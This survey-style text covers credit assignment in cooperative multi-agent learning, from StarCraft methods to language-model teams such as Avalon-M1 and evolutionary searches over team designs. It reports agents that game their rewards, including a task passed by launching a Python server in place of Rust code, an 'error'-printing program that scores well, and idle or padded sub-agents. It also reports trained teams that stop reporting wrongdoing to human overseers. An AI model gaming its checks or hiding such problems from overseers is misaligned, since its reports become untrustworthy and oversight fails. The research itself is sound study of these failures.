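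Members can also become lazy. Sunehag and colleagues described the problem in 2017, first demonstrating it with a single controller that chose the actions of two players. Once one player learned something useful, the other's exploration tended to lower the joint reward, so the controller learned to leave it idle. They took their soccer example, in which the weaker player stops shooting, from Matthew Hausknecht's 2016 doctoral thesis. Language models trained on a shared reward can become lazy too.

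### Rewarding the difference a member makes

The most direct remedy is to pay each member for the difference its own action made. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this idea, known as difference rewards, to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer from 2001. In one common form, member a receives

Dₐ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ₐ, cₐ))

Here r is the team's reward, s is the situation, and u is the list of all members' actions. The second term is the reward the team would have earned if member a had taken a default action c and the others had acted as they did.

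In the doubling game, with keeping one's point as the default, a contributor receives a difference reward of 1 and a cheat receives 0, whatever the others do. The teammates' choices cancel out, so they don't obscure the member's own effect. A member also can't gain by cheating. Its action doesn't affect the second term, so it can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's reward.

Difference rewards credit each agent with the amount the team's reward would fall without that agent, so the credits need not add up to the team's reward. If two robots push a token that takes two to move, each gets full credit, because the token would not have moved without both. If a third robot joins them, none gets any credit, because any two of them would have moved the token without the third.

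The drawback is that the second term describes something that never happened, so the trainer has to choose a sensible default action and simulate the result separately for every member. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that StarCraft, like the real world, can't be replayed in this way.

Their method, COMA, estimates the missing term instead. During training, a network called a critic sees the whole situation and all members' actions, and learns to predict the team's future reward, Q. COMA then judges member a's action by

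Aₐ = Q(s, u) − Σ πₐ(u′) Q(s, (u₋ₐ, u′))

The sum runs over every action u′ the member could have taken, with each action weighted by the probability πₐ that the member's policy would choose it. This average, called a counterfactual baseline, replaces the default action. Suppose a member of the doubling game contributes half the time. If its three teammates contribute, the team earns 8 if the member contributes and 7 if it doesn't, so the baseline is 7.5. Contributing then scores +0.5 and keeping scores −0.5. If all three teammates keep their points, the team earns 5 if the member contributes and 4 if it doesn't, so the scores are the same.

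Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles in which each agent controlled one unit, observed only its surroundings, and received the same reward as its teammates. The table shows the average percentage of battles won. The independent agents' critics received only the information available to the agents.

| Team | Independent agents (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
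|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The counterfactual baseline added between 4 and 10 percentage points. In three of the four battles, giving the critic a full view of the situation helped more. With the mixed team of dragoons and zealots, COMA still did worse than a simple rule under which every unit advanced and attacked one enemy at a time.

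### Splitting up a prediction

Value decomposition, the method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, splits up the prediction of the team's reward instead of comparing alternatives. Each member i has a network that gives a value Qᵢ to each action aᵢ it could take, given what it has observed, hᵢ. The team's predicted future reward is the sum:

Q_total = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

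Training compares the sum of the members' action values with the reward the team receives and adjusts all the networks together. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) explains that a member receives credit according to how well its own situation and action predict the team's result. After training, each member picks its highest-valued action, which also gives the highest sum.

The team's total in the doubling game splits exactly into one part per member, because each member adds 2 points if it contributes and 1 if it does not. Sunehag and colleagues found a similar split in a game called Fetch, in which two players carry objects back to a base. The team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, and the points did not show which player had earned them. Even so, each player's value rose mainly before its own pick-ups and deliveries.

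Across seven two-player tasks, with ten runs each, agents with value decomposition did much better than independent agents or a single controller. But on a Fetch map with only one corridor, one player still became lazy unless both used the same network weights. Sharing weights presumably helps because whatever one player learns is immediately available to the other. Weight sharing caused problems in another game, where one player's points were worth ten times as much as the other's.

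A sum of separate values for each agent also can't represent every team reward. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B. The first B adds 1 and the second adds 7, so no separate values for the two agents can add up to all of these totals.

QMIX relaxes this restriction. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the members' values with a "mixing" network instead of a plain sum. The network can take almost any form that satisfies one condition:

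∂Q_total / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every member a

Raising one member's value must never lower the team's. The method enforces this by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network, and another network adjusts those weights to the situation. As with a sum, each member can choose its best action alone, and the mixing network is needed only during training.

QMIX can represent the game that pays 0, 1 and 8. It can't represent the game if the team earns 2 when both agents choose A, because then each agent's better choice depends on what the other does. The same is true of the climbing game from cooperative coevolution, where row 1 is the best response to column 1 and the worst to column 2. Rashid and colleagues nevertheless found that QMIX learned faster and performed better than independent agents, value decomposition and COMA on a new set of StarCraft battles, which became a standard test.

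### Plain PPO on the team's reward

A much simpler method later did as well on the same battles. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) used PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had also trained OpenAI Five. Every agent received the team's reward, and the method did not estimate how much each agent had contributed to it. The network that predicted future rewards received only the agent's own observations in one version, and information about the whole battle as well in the other.

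The version with only local information did at least as well as QMIX on 21 of 23 maps, and the version with more information did so on all 23. On many of the maps every method won nearly every battle, so the harder maps are more informative. The table shows the median percentage of battles won over six runs.

| Battle | PPO, local information | PPO, wider information | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 93.0 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
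| 5 marines against 6 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |

PPO also beat QMIX by a wide margin in short soccer exercises. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the version of PPO with local information scored 24.0 with two players, slightly above value decomposition's 23.8, but 20.8 with five players, below value decomposition's 21.3. The version with wider information scored 23.0 with five. These results would be expected if credit becomes harder to assign as teams grow, but a local view may also miss more of a five-player game.

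These results show that an engineer should try the plain team reward before adding anything more elaborate, at least for teams of similar agents in a fast simulator. Credit assignment may still be important. PPO may have done well because the agents trained for a long time, up to ten million steps in the StarCraft battles and 25 or 50 million in the soccer exercises, and because they shared one network in all these games. With a shared network, each update averages the experience of the whole team, so much of the noise from teammates cancels out. Yu and colleagues found that sharing weights made learning more efficient, but they did not test whether it explains PPO's success.

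Berner and colleagues also trained OpenAI Five with a reward based only on whether the team won or lost. The agents reached a rating of 155, well above the scripted player's, but learned much more slowly than with the detailed rewards.

### Who gets the credit for a shared soup

When a task needs intermediate rewards, who receives them can matter a great deal. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested this in a layout of Overcooked, the shared-kitchen game, in which a counter separates two chefs. One can reach the ingredients and must pass them to the other, who cooks. Delivering a three-onion soup earns 20 points, which the chefs always split equally. With no other reward, they never learned to deliver a soup.

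The game's standard bonuses give 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a useful dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. When the chefs split these bonuses equally, they averaged 65.6 points per game from deliveries. When the same bonuses went only to the chef who performed each action, they averaged 0.4.

Urgun and Gungor repeated the test with better rewards, which a language model had written after seeing measurements of which actions earlier versions encouraged. For each ingredient placed in the pot, these rewards gave 4.5 points to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier, the split that a team spirit of 0.5 would produce. The chefs earned about 68 points per game. When the cook received all 6 points instead, their earnings again fell to 0.4, and useful ingredients placed in the pot fell from 13.8 per game to 2.1.

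Both chefs ran on the same network, so the team was clonal, but it failed because its members learned from separate rewards. The supplier was lazy rather than cheating, since it would have received half of the 20 points for every soup it helped deliver, but that reward came too late and too rarely for it to learn from. Its share of the intermediate credit gave it an incentive to pass ingredients long before the pair could complete an order.

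The experiments covered only two agents and one layout, with five runs per condition. The effect also depends on the learning algorithm keeping a separate reward for each agent. An algorithm that sums the rewards into one team total, as many do, is unaffected by how a designer divides them.

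## Language-model teams trained on one shared reward

The plain team reward that worked well in StarCraft battles can also train teams of language models. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a small company in which a chief agent hires up to eight specialists. Each member learned almost entirely from the team's result, with no estimate of its individual contribution.

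The trained teams beat a single agent on most tests, although most of the gain came from using more compute. They also learned to organise and check their work. But in two of three safety tests, they became much less likely to report a problem to people outside the team. Other researchers found that a shared reward left one of two partners idle, and several research groups have tried rewarding members separately.

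### A chief and up to eight specialists

General Reasoning built Avalon-M1 from an open language model with 120 billion parameters. It trained the model to imitate about 38,000 examples from a different model, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, trading and scientific analysis.

At the start of a task, the chief decides how many specialists to hire and gives each a role, such as data engineer. The members share files and a message board, and any member can read everything that another has read or written. The chief can hire and fire throughout the task.

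All members run on the same weights, so the team is clonal. They differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. Cells in an Avida group similarly took on different jobs by exchanging messages and sensing their position. Each team lasts for one task.

### The reward, the deadline and the hiring penalty

For each task, the program runs 16 teams and adds up the reward that each team earns. Training raises the probability of every token (a short piece of text) that a team's members wrote if the team's total is above the average of the 16, and lowers it if the total is below. The only individual signals are small penalties for malformed or failed commands.

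Suppose the average team passes 50 tests on a programming task and one team passes 60. Training reinforces everything that team's members wrote, including a bug that a specialist introduced and a teammate then fixed. The method relies on such mistakes being more common in losing teams than in winning ones, and that difference shows only over many runs. Each update drew on about 3,200 runs early in training and up to 14,400 later.

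A shared reward removes any reason for members to compete but doesn't encourage them to work in parallel. If one agent can eventually reach the same score alone, hiring others brings no extra reward. Zarov and colleagues therefore set a deadline and counted only the reward a team had earned by then. The deadline increased from two hours at the start of training to just over five by the end.

Suppose a task has 100 tests and a single agent gets 20 of them to pass per hour. In a team of three, each agent manages only 15 per hour because it spends time on messages. Both the single agent and the team reach 100 if there is no deadline, but after two hours the single agent has reached 40 and the team 90. A deadline gives the team this advantage only on tasks where partial progress counts, so the researchers concentrated on those. Typically, between 35% and 50% of runs lasted until the deadline.

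They also gave each run a hiring limit and reduced the reward for every place the chief left unfilled. This made the model practise working in teams, but hiring a specialist avoids the penalty even if the specialist does nothing. Some of the hiring during training may therefore have been due more to the penalty than to any need for help.

### What the teams gained

The average score on 16 tests, across single agents and teams of three different sizes, rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it. The table shows the final model's percentage scores on six of these tests. In the last column, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model chose one of their answers.

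| Test | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires | One agent, as many tokens as the 8-hire team | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
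| BrowseComp-Internal (searching) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (programming) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Teams with up to eight hires beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 tests, and their average lead over all 16 was 3.6 points. Larger teams were not always better, and there was no clear benefit on programming. The SWE-Bench results are noisy because that test has only 51 tasks, so the gap between 27.5% and 23.5% is a difference of two tasks.

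Much of the team's gain did not depend on cooperation. A single agent made to work until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team recovered about four fifths of the team's pooled gain on the tests where the team had done better. Eight separate attempts scored within a point of the team on average. The team's clearest advantage was speed. The researchers estimated that it took about a third as long as the single agent with equal tokens and a little over half as long as the separate attempts.

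These comparisons use one trained model in different ways, so they don't show whether training on team results produces a better model than ordinary training. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. Two other models did worse as eight-hire teams than alone on 12 of the 16 tests, which suggests that Avalon's training taught it to use the team's tools, but the other models may have struggled because they had never used those tools.

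### How the teams changed during training

In software-building tasks, "Lead Engineers" made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 steps and 11% by the end. They did little managing, using 6.5% of their commands for coordination, compared with 31% for other specialists. They issued twice as many of the commands that did the actual work as those specialists did. Teammates read a lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's.

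The share of plans that split the building work by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers, rose from 22% to 49%. Zarov and colleagues compare the arrangement with one main builder to a surgical team, where one person operates and the others assist.

Members also checked one another's work more often, and the share of runs with at least one review rose from 40% to 67%. In one mathematics task, a critic found a counterexample to a teammate's proof, so the team submitted another member's proof and got full marks. Reviewers could also be wrong. One wrongly corrected an accurate description of a molecule, and the author of the description had to fix the mistake.

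The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. Part of this increase may be because the average run grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours, which gave members more time to make at least one offer. Longer runs can't explain the increase in reviewing, because the tokens spent on reviews per hour also tripled. Under a shared reward, a member benefits as much from helping a teammate make progress as from making the same progress itself.

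Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. On long tasks, eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much code as one. Among runs on the same task, teams that coordinated a moderate amount did best.

It is hard to say how much of this structure came from the team reward, because the designers supplied the chief and the original model had already learned a great deal about how companies work from human writing. Zarov and colleagues describe a test by Anthropic in which a hundred copies of an already trained model, given only messaging tools, settled into two tiers on a mathematics task. A hierarchy can therefore appear without training on team results. The researchers say they can't tell how much each of Avalon's new habits contributed to its scores.

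### Games in which members could lose by cooperating

In Avalon, teammates shared every reward during training. Zarov and colleagues then put versions of the model saved from step 50 onwards into games where each agent had its own payoff.

In a public goods game, agents contributed 49% of their points at step 50, 81% at step 100 and only 31% at step 150. Contributions partly recovered to 51% by step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. The agents evidently could still cooperate, but without punishment their contributions fell as the game went on. From step 150, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs.

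The stag hunt showed a steadier decline. Each of eight agents chose between hunting a stag, which paid more but needed at least six hunters, and catching a hare, which always paid 4 points. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Groups succeeded in nearly every round at step 50, but in only about half by step 200.

An agent earns more from the stag if enough others join in, so choosing the hare isn't cheating. The later agents mentioned the hare's safety more often in their reasoning, but explicit talk of self-interest did not increase. Similarly, in the climbing game, an option that does tolerably with unreliable partners displaces the best joint choice.

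In a third game, agents in two rival groups divided up tokens. They spent 56% of their tokens against the other group at step 50, about 2% at steps 150 to 165, and 10–12% towards the end. But they kept much of what they saved, and never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited both groups.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation lasted when the rules enforced it or it was advantageous within the game, and weakened when it depended on trust. This fits most of the results. It is less clear that the shared reward caused the changes, because they did not run these games with a model trained alone on the same tasks.

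### Refusing without reporting

The same study tested whether teams would join in wrongdoing and whether they would tell a human about it. Each version of the model went through three scenarios, with 30 runs of each.

| Scenario | Took part in the wrongdoing | Reported it at step 50 | Reported it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control away from a human committee | None of 2,400 agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
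| Engineers are asked to sign a doctored safety report | At most 1% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at the lowest point, 53% at step 200 |
| Other agents press the team to join a cyberattack | No agents | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |

Refusal therefore stayed almost universal, but reporting collapsed in two scenarios. In the doctored-report scenario, reporting fell and then recovered, with no statistically significant change overall.

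For most of training, the agents still recognised the problem and thought about alerting someone. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered doing so in 97–100% of runs up to step 180. By step 200, the share had fallen to 70%.

Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity and suspect it arose because training never rewarded members for reporting to anyone outside the team. They acknowledge that their experiments don't test this explanation. It seems plausible, since writing to a regulator uses time before the deadline and adds nothing to the team's score. But training a single agent only on its task results wouldn't reward reporting either, so the problem may not be specific to teams.

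### The partner that stopped contributing

In the pair that Zhang and colleagues studied, a planner and a reasoning agent took turns on mathematics problems, and the reasoning agent became lazy. Both received credit for the final answer, but the training formula divided that credit by the number of turns, T:

Update from one turn = Z / T

Here Z is the update the turn would otherwise produce. The division was meant to stop long exchanges from dominating the training.

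Suppose two exchanges begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. If Z is the same for both, training reinforces the choice that led to the shorter exchange twice as strongly. Zhang and colleagues found that, early in training, exchanges with blank or copied replies had fewer turns, so the formula reinforced those replies more strongly.

When both answers are wrong, the formula seems to favour longer exchanges, although they write that it favours shorter ones. Dividing by a smaller number makes a penalty larger, just as it does a reward. The bias towards short exchanges therefore applies to successful ones, and its overall effect depends on how often the pair succeeds.

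To measure each agent's influence, they hid one of its turns from the model and checked how much the predictions for the next turn changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The table shows the accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pair before training | 75.0% |
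| Pair after training on the shared reward | 74.4% |
| The same, with instructions not to give trivial replies | 75.6% |
| One agent trained alone | 75.5% |
| Pair trained with the full remedy | 78.6% |

The first four results lie within six problems of one another, so the drop from 75.0% to 74.4% means little by itself. The important result is that training the pair brought no improvement. With the remedy, the pair solved about 15 more problems than the single agent.

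The remedy has three parts. The first removes the division by T. The second gives a turn extra credit for influencing the next one, and averages this influence over similar turns in other exchanges to reduce noise. The third lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards the agent for doing so if the discarded work had made a correct answer less likely.

All three parts helped, so correcting the formula alone was not enough. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% with the division left in, 45.3% without the credit for influence and 50.6% without restarts. Rewarding influence can also reward misleading turns, because they can influence the next turn as much as helpful ones do. Only the credit for the final answer counts against them.

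When a specialist on an Avalon team is idle, the team loses work that the specialist could have done before the deadline. In the two-agent system, an idle partner made successful exchanges shorter and so received more reinforcement. This difference may explain why equal credit worked better in Avalon. But the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure, and Avalon's tests score whole teams, so a specialist that adds nothing could easily go unnoticed.

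### Training only the coordinator

In Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 system, a coordinator assigns work to as many as 100 sub-agents. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed. According to Zarov and colleagues, it did this because it was unclear which agent deserved the credit and because joint training was unstable.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* gives the coordinator's reward as

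Reward = task result + λ₁ · (reward for working in parallel) + λ₂ · (reward for sub-agents that finish)

The second term encourages the coordinator to use sub-agents. On its own, this term could lead the coordinator to start sub-agents that do nothing useful, so the third term rewards it for having them finish their work. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights on both terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so only the task result counted by the end of training. The survey warns that a coordinator can then go back to doing everything itself.

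Avalon's deadline serves the same purpose as Kimi's reward for parallel work, but it is harder to exploit because extra agents help only if they raise the task score in time. Avalon's hiring penalty is easier to exploit than the deadline because it depends on how many agents are hired, not on what they do.

Training only the coordinator keeps the sub-agents from learning to be lazy, but it also keeps them from learning to review one another's work or to become good lead engineers. Credit also remains unclear, because when the coordinator starts a sub-agent and the task succeeds, the result doesn't show whether the coordinator would have succeeded without that sub-agent.

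### Ways to game a team's reward

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists five failures that recur in such teams:

- The coordinator starts sub-agents that do no useful work, in order to collect a bonus for parallelism.
- A member free rides or becomes lazy.
- Agents write longer messages because a judge gives credit for each message.
- Agents make needless calls to tools because each successful call earns credit.
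- The judge and the agents come from the same family of models and drift together, until the judge's scores carry no information.

Some of these problems also occur with single agents, which can make needless tool calls or mislead a judge. Only teams can have idle sub-agents or padded messages between members, and both arise mainly when a designer adds rewards for teamwork itself. A shared reward without these additions leaves less to exploit, though it can still produce members that contribute little.

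A shared reward doesn't prevent ordinary cheating on the task. Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to Avalon's training tasks. One team, asked to write a database server in Rust, wrote a small Rust program that started a Python server instead. In another task, a program that printed "error" every time scored 75% as much as the best legitimate solution. A shared reward may make such tricks spread faster, because when one member finds a trick, the reward reinforces everything the team wrote.

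The fifth failure may also be a risk for Avalon. GLM-5.2 supplied Avalon's first training examples and also graded its work on tasks without a simple right answer. Avalon could have learned to write in a way that this particular model gives high grades, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Whether each member needs its own credit

The survey argues that equal credit becomes a weak signal in long tasks. A message that exposes a flaw in the plan may save a 1,500-step run but gets no more credit than a routine message. Avalon shows that training can still work under these conditions, since some of its runs contained millions of tokens. But Zarov and colleagues needed thousands of runs for each update and doubt that their method alone would scale to teams of hundreds.

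A compromise is to mix the team's reward with one for each role, as OpenAI Five did with team spirit. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, used

Agent's reward = α · team reward + reward for its own role

and set α to 1. In a pair where one agent writes a program and the other writes tests for it, the team reward is the program's pass rate on a trusted set of tests. The tester's own reward is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. This discourages faulty tests, but a test so easy that any program would pass it also earns full marks. The designer has to rely on the team reward to make the tester look for real bugs.

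The same method also assigns credit more precisely by having an agent produce four candidate actions at each turn and comparing their rewards. Because all four start from the same situation, the differences in reward can't come from what teammates did earlier. On long planning tasks, Zhao and colleagues' teams reached 96% to 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14% to 47% for single agents. The teams differed from the single agents in structure, rewards and sampling, so the comparison doesn't show how much the role rewards contributed.

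*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the team's score among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Suppose three robots push a token that takes two to move. The token starts to move when the second robot arrives, and each robot is second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. Difference rewards would give them none.

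An exact calculation takes a lot of computing time because it needs a score for every possible subset of the team, and a team of nine agents has 512 subsets. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying a recorded run up to the first turn of a missing member and continuing from there, which would save some of the computation. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

They also argue that approving every step of a successful run leaves free riding unpunished, which is true within one run. But Avalon's training compares 16 teams on the same task, and a team with an idle member will tend to score lower than one in which everybody works. If the work matters, equal credit therefore discourages idleness on average, though slowly and with a lot of noise.

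Crediting each agent separately therefore helps a team learn from fewer runs, but it isn't strictly necessary. It probably matters most for small projects that can't do thousands of runs per update. Avalon's chief already has to score each specialist from 0 to 10 at the end of a task. Training could use these scores instead of Shapley values, which take more compute, though the chief might learn to give scores that don't reflect the work.

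None of these schemes would by itself restore the reports to human overseers. Shapley values only divide the team's score among its members, so if that score doesn't include what the team tells outsiders, no member gets credit for reporting to them. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding such reports directly.

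## Evolutionary search over whole designs of language-model teams

Every member of an Avalon team ran on the same weights, and training changed those weights. An engineer can instead leave the weights alone and search for a better team design. A design specifies each member's role, instructions, tools and underlying model, and who passes work to whom. A search program runs each design on some tasks, gives the whole team one score, and has a language model alter or combine the better designs to make new ones.

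Team members have no scores of their own and don't reproduce separately, so none can spread in a way that harms its team. But a whole design can still exploit a flaw in the scoring, and at least one design has done so. Evolved designs usually beat the hand-made designs they start from, though the gains only partly carry over to new tasks. Few studies compare evolved designs with a single agent on the same budget.

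### From an archive to a search tree

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a language model write each design as a short Python program. Their search keeps an archive, which starts with hand-made designs such as a debate between several copies of a model. In each of 25 or 30 rounds, GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new design, checks that it is novel and writes the code. The search then tests the design on sample questions and adds it to the archive with its score. Every team member runs on GPT-3.5, a cheaper model.

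Later designs often built on earlier ones. On visual puzzles, a design from round 3 produced several answers, refined them and combined the best. Many later designs reused this pattern. The best design merged three ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first. On mathematics problems in several languages, the search found a design that scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-made one. On graduate-level science questions, the search's design scored 34.6% and the best hand-made one 31.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

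It is less clear that the archive caused these gains. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) varied which earlier designs the language model could see. The table shows how well the best design from each search did on new questions.

| Designs shown to the language model | Mathematics | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| No search (best hand-made design) | 38.4% | 49.0% |
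| Every earlier design, as in ADAS | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| Only the seven hand-made designs | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| The seven best designs so far | 53.5% | 55.2% |

Showing the model only the best designs, as an evolutionary algorithm would, worked better than showing it all of them. But showing it none of the designs the search had already found worked about as well. Much of the gain may therefore come from writing many designs and keeping the best one, and little of it from inheritance. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so small differences mean little.

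*AFlow* (2024) arranges designs in a tree, with each new design descending from one parent. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of a search its authors ran with AFlow. The program picks a parent from the four best designs, partly at random. A language model reads the parent's code and score history and proposes an edit, which might add a step or reword a role's instructions. The program then runs the new design and records its score in the tree, where it can guide later edits.

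Such searches normally discard everything except the winner. Cadet and colleagues kept all 28,568 working designs from 1,701 searches on 26 kinds of puzzle, and looked for features that went with higher scores. Designs in which members took turns adding to a shared document scored 13.5 percentage points higher than debates. Detailed instructions with marked places for inserting context went with scores 11.8 points higher. Designs that began with independent solvers, whose answers another agent then merged, scored 4.5 points lower than the rest. These differences held up in searches that the researchers had set aside for checking. But the search program didn't assign features at random, so other differences between the designs may partly explain the results.

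### One round of EvoMAS

*EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents each team as a structured configuration instead of free-form code. The configuration lists the agents, specifies each one's model, instructions and tools, and sets which agents receive its output. This makes designs less likely to crash, and on every benchmark at least 96.8% of the generated teams ran successfully. *EvoMAS* evolves a separate team for each task.

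1. A language model, the designer, picks a few designs from a pool and adapts them to the task. The pool starts with teams that people designed.
2. The program runs these teams on the task. Another language model judges the results without seeing the correct answer.
3. The designer reads the record of what the members did and makes a new design. A mutation changes one kind of component, such as the instructions or the connections between agents. A crossover takes all the connections from one parent, then fills each position with instructions, models and tools from either parent.
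4. The program runs and scores the new team. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a few times, usually three.
5. The best-scoring design supplies the answer and joins the pool for later tasks. A summary of which changes helped goes into a memory that the designer can consult.

The score subtracts running costs from the judge's rating:

Score = rating − β · (tokens + 1,000 · seconds)

Each second therefore costs as much as 1,000 tokens, and β sets how much costs matter overall.

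Suppose one parent has three solvers whose answers go to a selector that often picks the wrong one. The other parent has a planner, a solver and a careful checker working in sequence. A crossover could keep the first parent's connections and give the selector the checker's instructions. If the new team scores best, the program adds the whole design to the pool.

The table compares EvoMAS with other methods on reasoning puzzles (BBEH), office tasks (WorkBench) and two sets of real software bugs (SWE-Bench). Except in the last row, each figure is the method's best result with any of three models.

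| Method | BBEH | WorkBench | SWE-Bench-Lite | SWE-Bench-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 37.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% | 56.4% |
| Best human-designed team | 46.2% | 39.3% | 46.1% | 44.3% |
| EvoAgent | 48.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| EvoMAS, one model for all members | 52.8% | 44.5% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| EvoMAS, a model chosen for each role | 58.7% | 48.9% | 52.9% | 63.8% |

EvoMAS scored highest on all four tests. On SWE-Bench-Lite, however, it did worse when it chose a model for each role than when it used the strongest coding model for every role. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also state that EvoMAS beat every baseline on SWE-Bench-Verified even with the weakest designer they tried, but in their results it scored 56.4% with that designer, the same as the best single agent.

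Much of EvoMAS's success depended on the human designs in its starting pool. On a smaller set of 460 reasoning questions, it scored 49.1% with three human-designed teams in the pool, but no more than 33.5% when it started from a single agent. Adding two more human designs lowered the score to 44.1%, perhaps because the added designs were worse starting points. Evolution improved on the starting designs by 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points with various non-empty pools. Three rounds of changes worked slightly better than five.

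### Crossover with a record of each parent's mistakes

Two designs with the same score can fail for different reasons, so *GRAFT*, by Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues (2026), gives the language model examples of what each parent design got right and wrong.

The program keeps five designs. For each new design, it draws three candidates at random and takes the best as one parent, then chooses a second, different parent the same way. The language model receives both parents' code and scores, along with up to three successes and six failures from each, but not the correct answers. It combines the parents and adds changes of its own. After making and testing two new designs, the program keeps the best five of all seven. It runs fifteen such rounds, testing 30 new designs in total.

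Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players must make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. Each parent solves half the puzzles. One checks that an answer equals 24 but would still accept 6 × 4 when the numbers are 1, 3, 4 and 6. A language model that is shown such a failure can keep the existing check and add another that counts the numbers. Without the examples, it has to guess what is missing.

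In six tests with a single open model, GRAFT's designs averaged 82.0%, compared with 72.2% for the best rival search and 67.1% for ADAS. Much of this lead comes from one test, a set of hard calculations on which GRAFT scored 96.5% and the rival 53.8%. Without that test, the averages would be 79.1% and 75.9%. The ranking also changed with the models. On one set of programming questions, the rival scored 62.0% to GRAFT's 53.9% with one designer, but 46.4% to GRAFT's 60.2% with another.

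To test whether the examples helped, Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the same search without them. On mathematics, the examples raised the score from 56.7% to 91.6%, but on visual puzzles only from 56.7% to 58.0%. They explain that many of the mathematics failures occurred because answers came in a form the scoring program didn't accept. A design that converted every answer to the right form could fix all of these failures at once. This is useful engineering, but it gives little evidence of how well the members worked together.

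Another task shows how designs inherited fixes for a similar mistake across generations. Agents had to predict the input that would make a Python function return a given result. The hand-made designs often found the right values but packed them into a single object, so the function failed. In generation 5, the language model added an agent that reported how many inputs the function needed. In generation 6, it required the answer to be a single expression, and in generation 10, it made the design unpack the inputs before calling the function. The score on the questions used for the search rose from 53.9% to 59.4% and then 68.8%. The final design, from generation 12, scored 68.0% on new questions, compared with 41.5% for the best hand-made design. AFlow reached 64.1% on the same questions, so other kinds of search could also fix much of the problem.

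### What gets copied

ADAS, AFlow, EvoMAS and GRAFT score the team and pass on its design. They can build the same team from that design any number of times, much as an Avida group could grow from a single cell. A good combination of members therefore survives intact, as it did in the Pittsburgh approach to rule sets. The members may be alike or different, since several roles can share one model or each can have its own.

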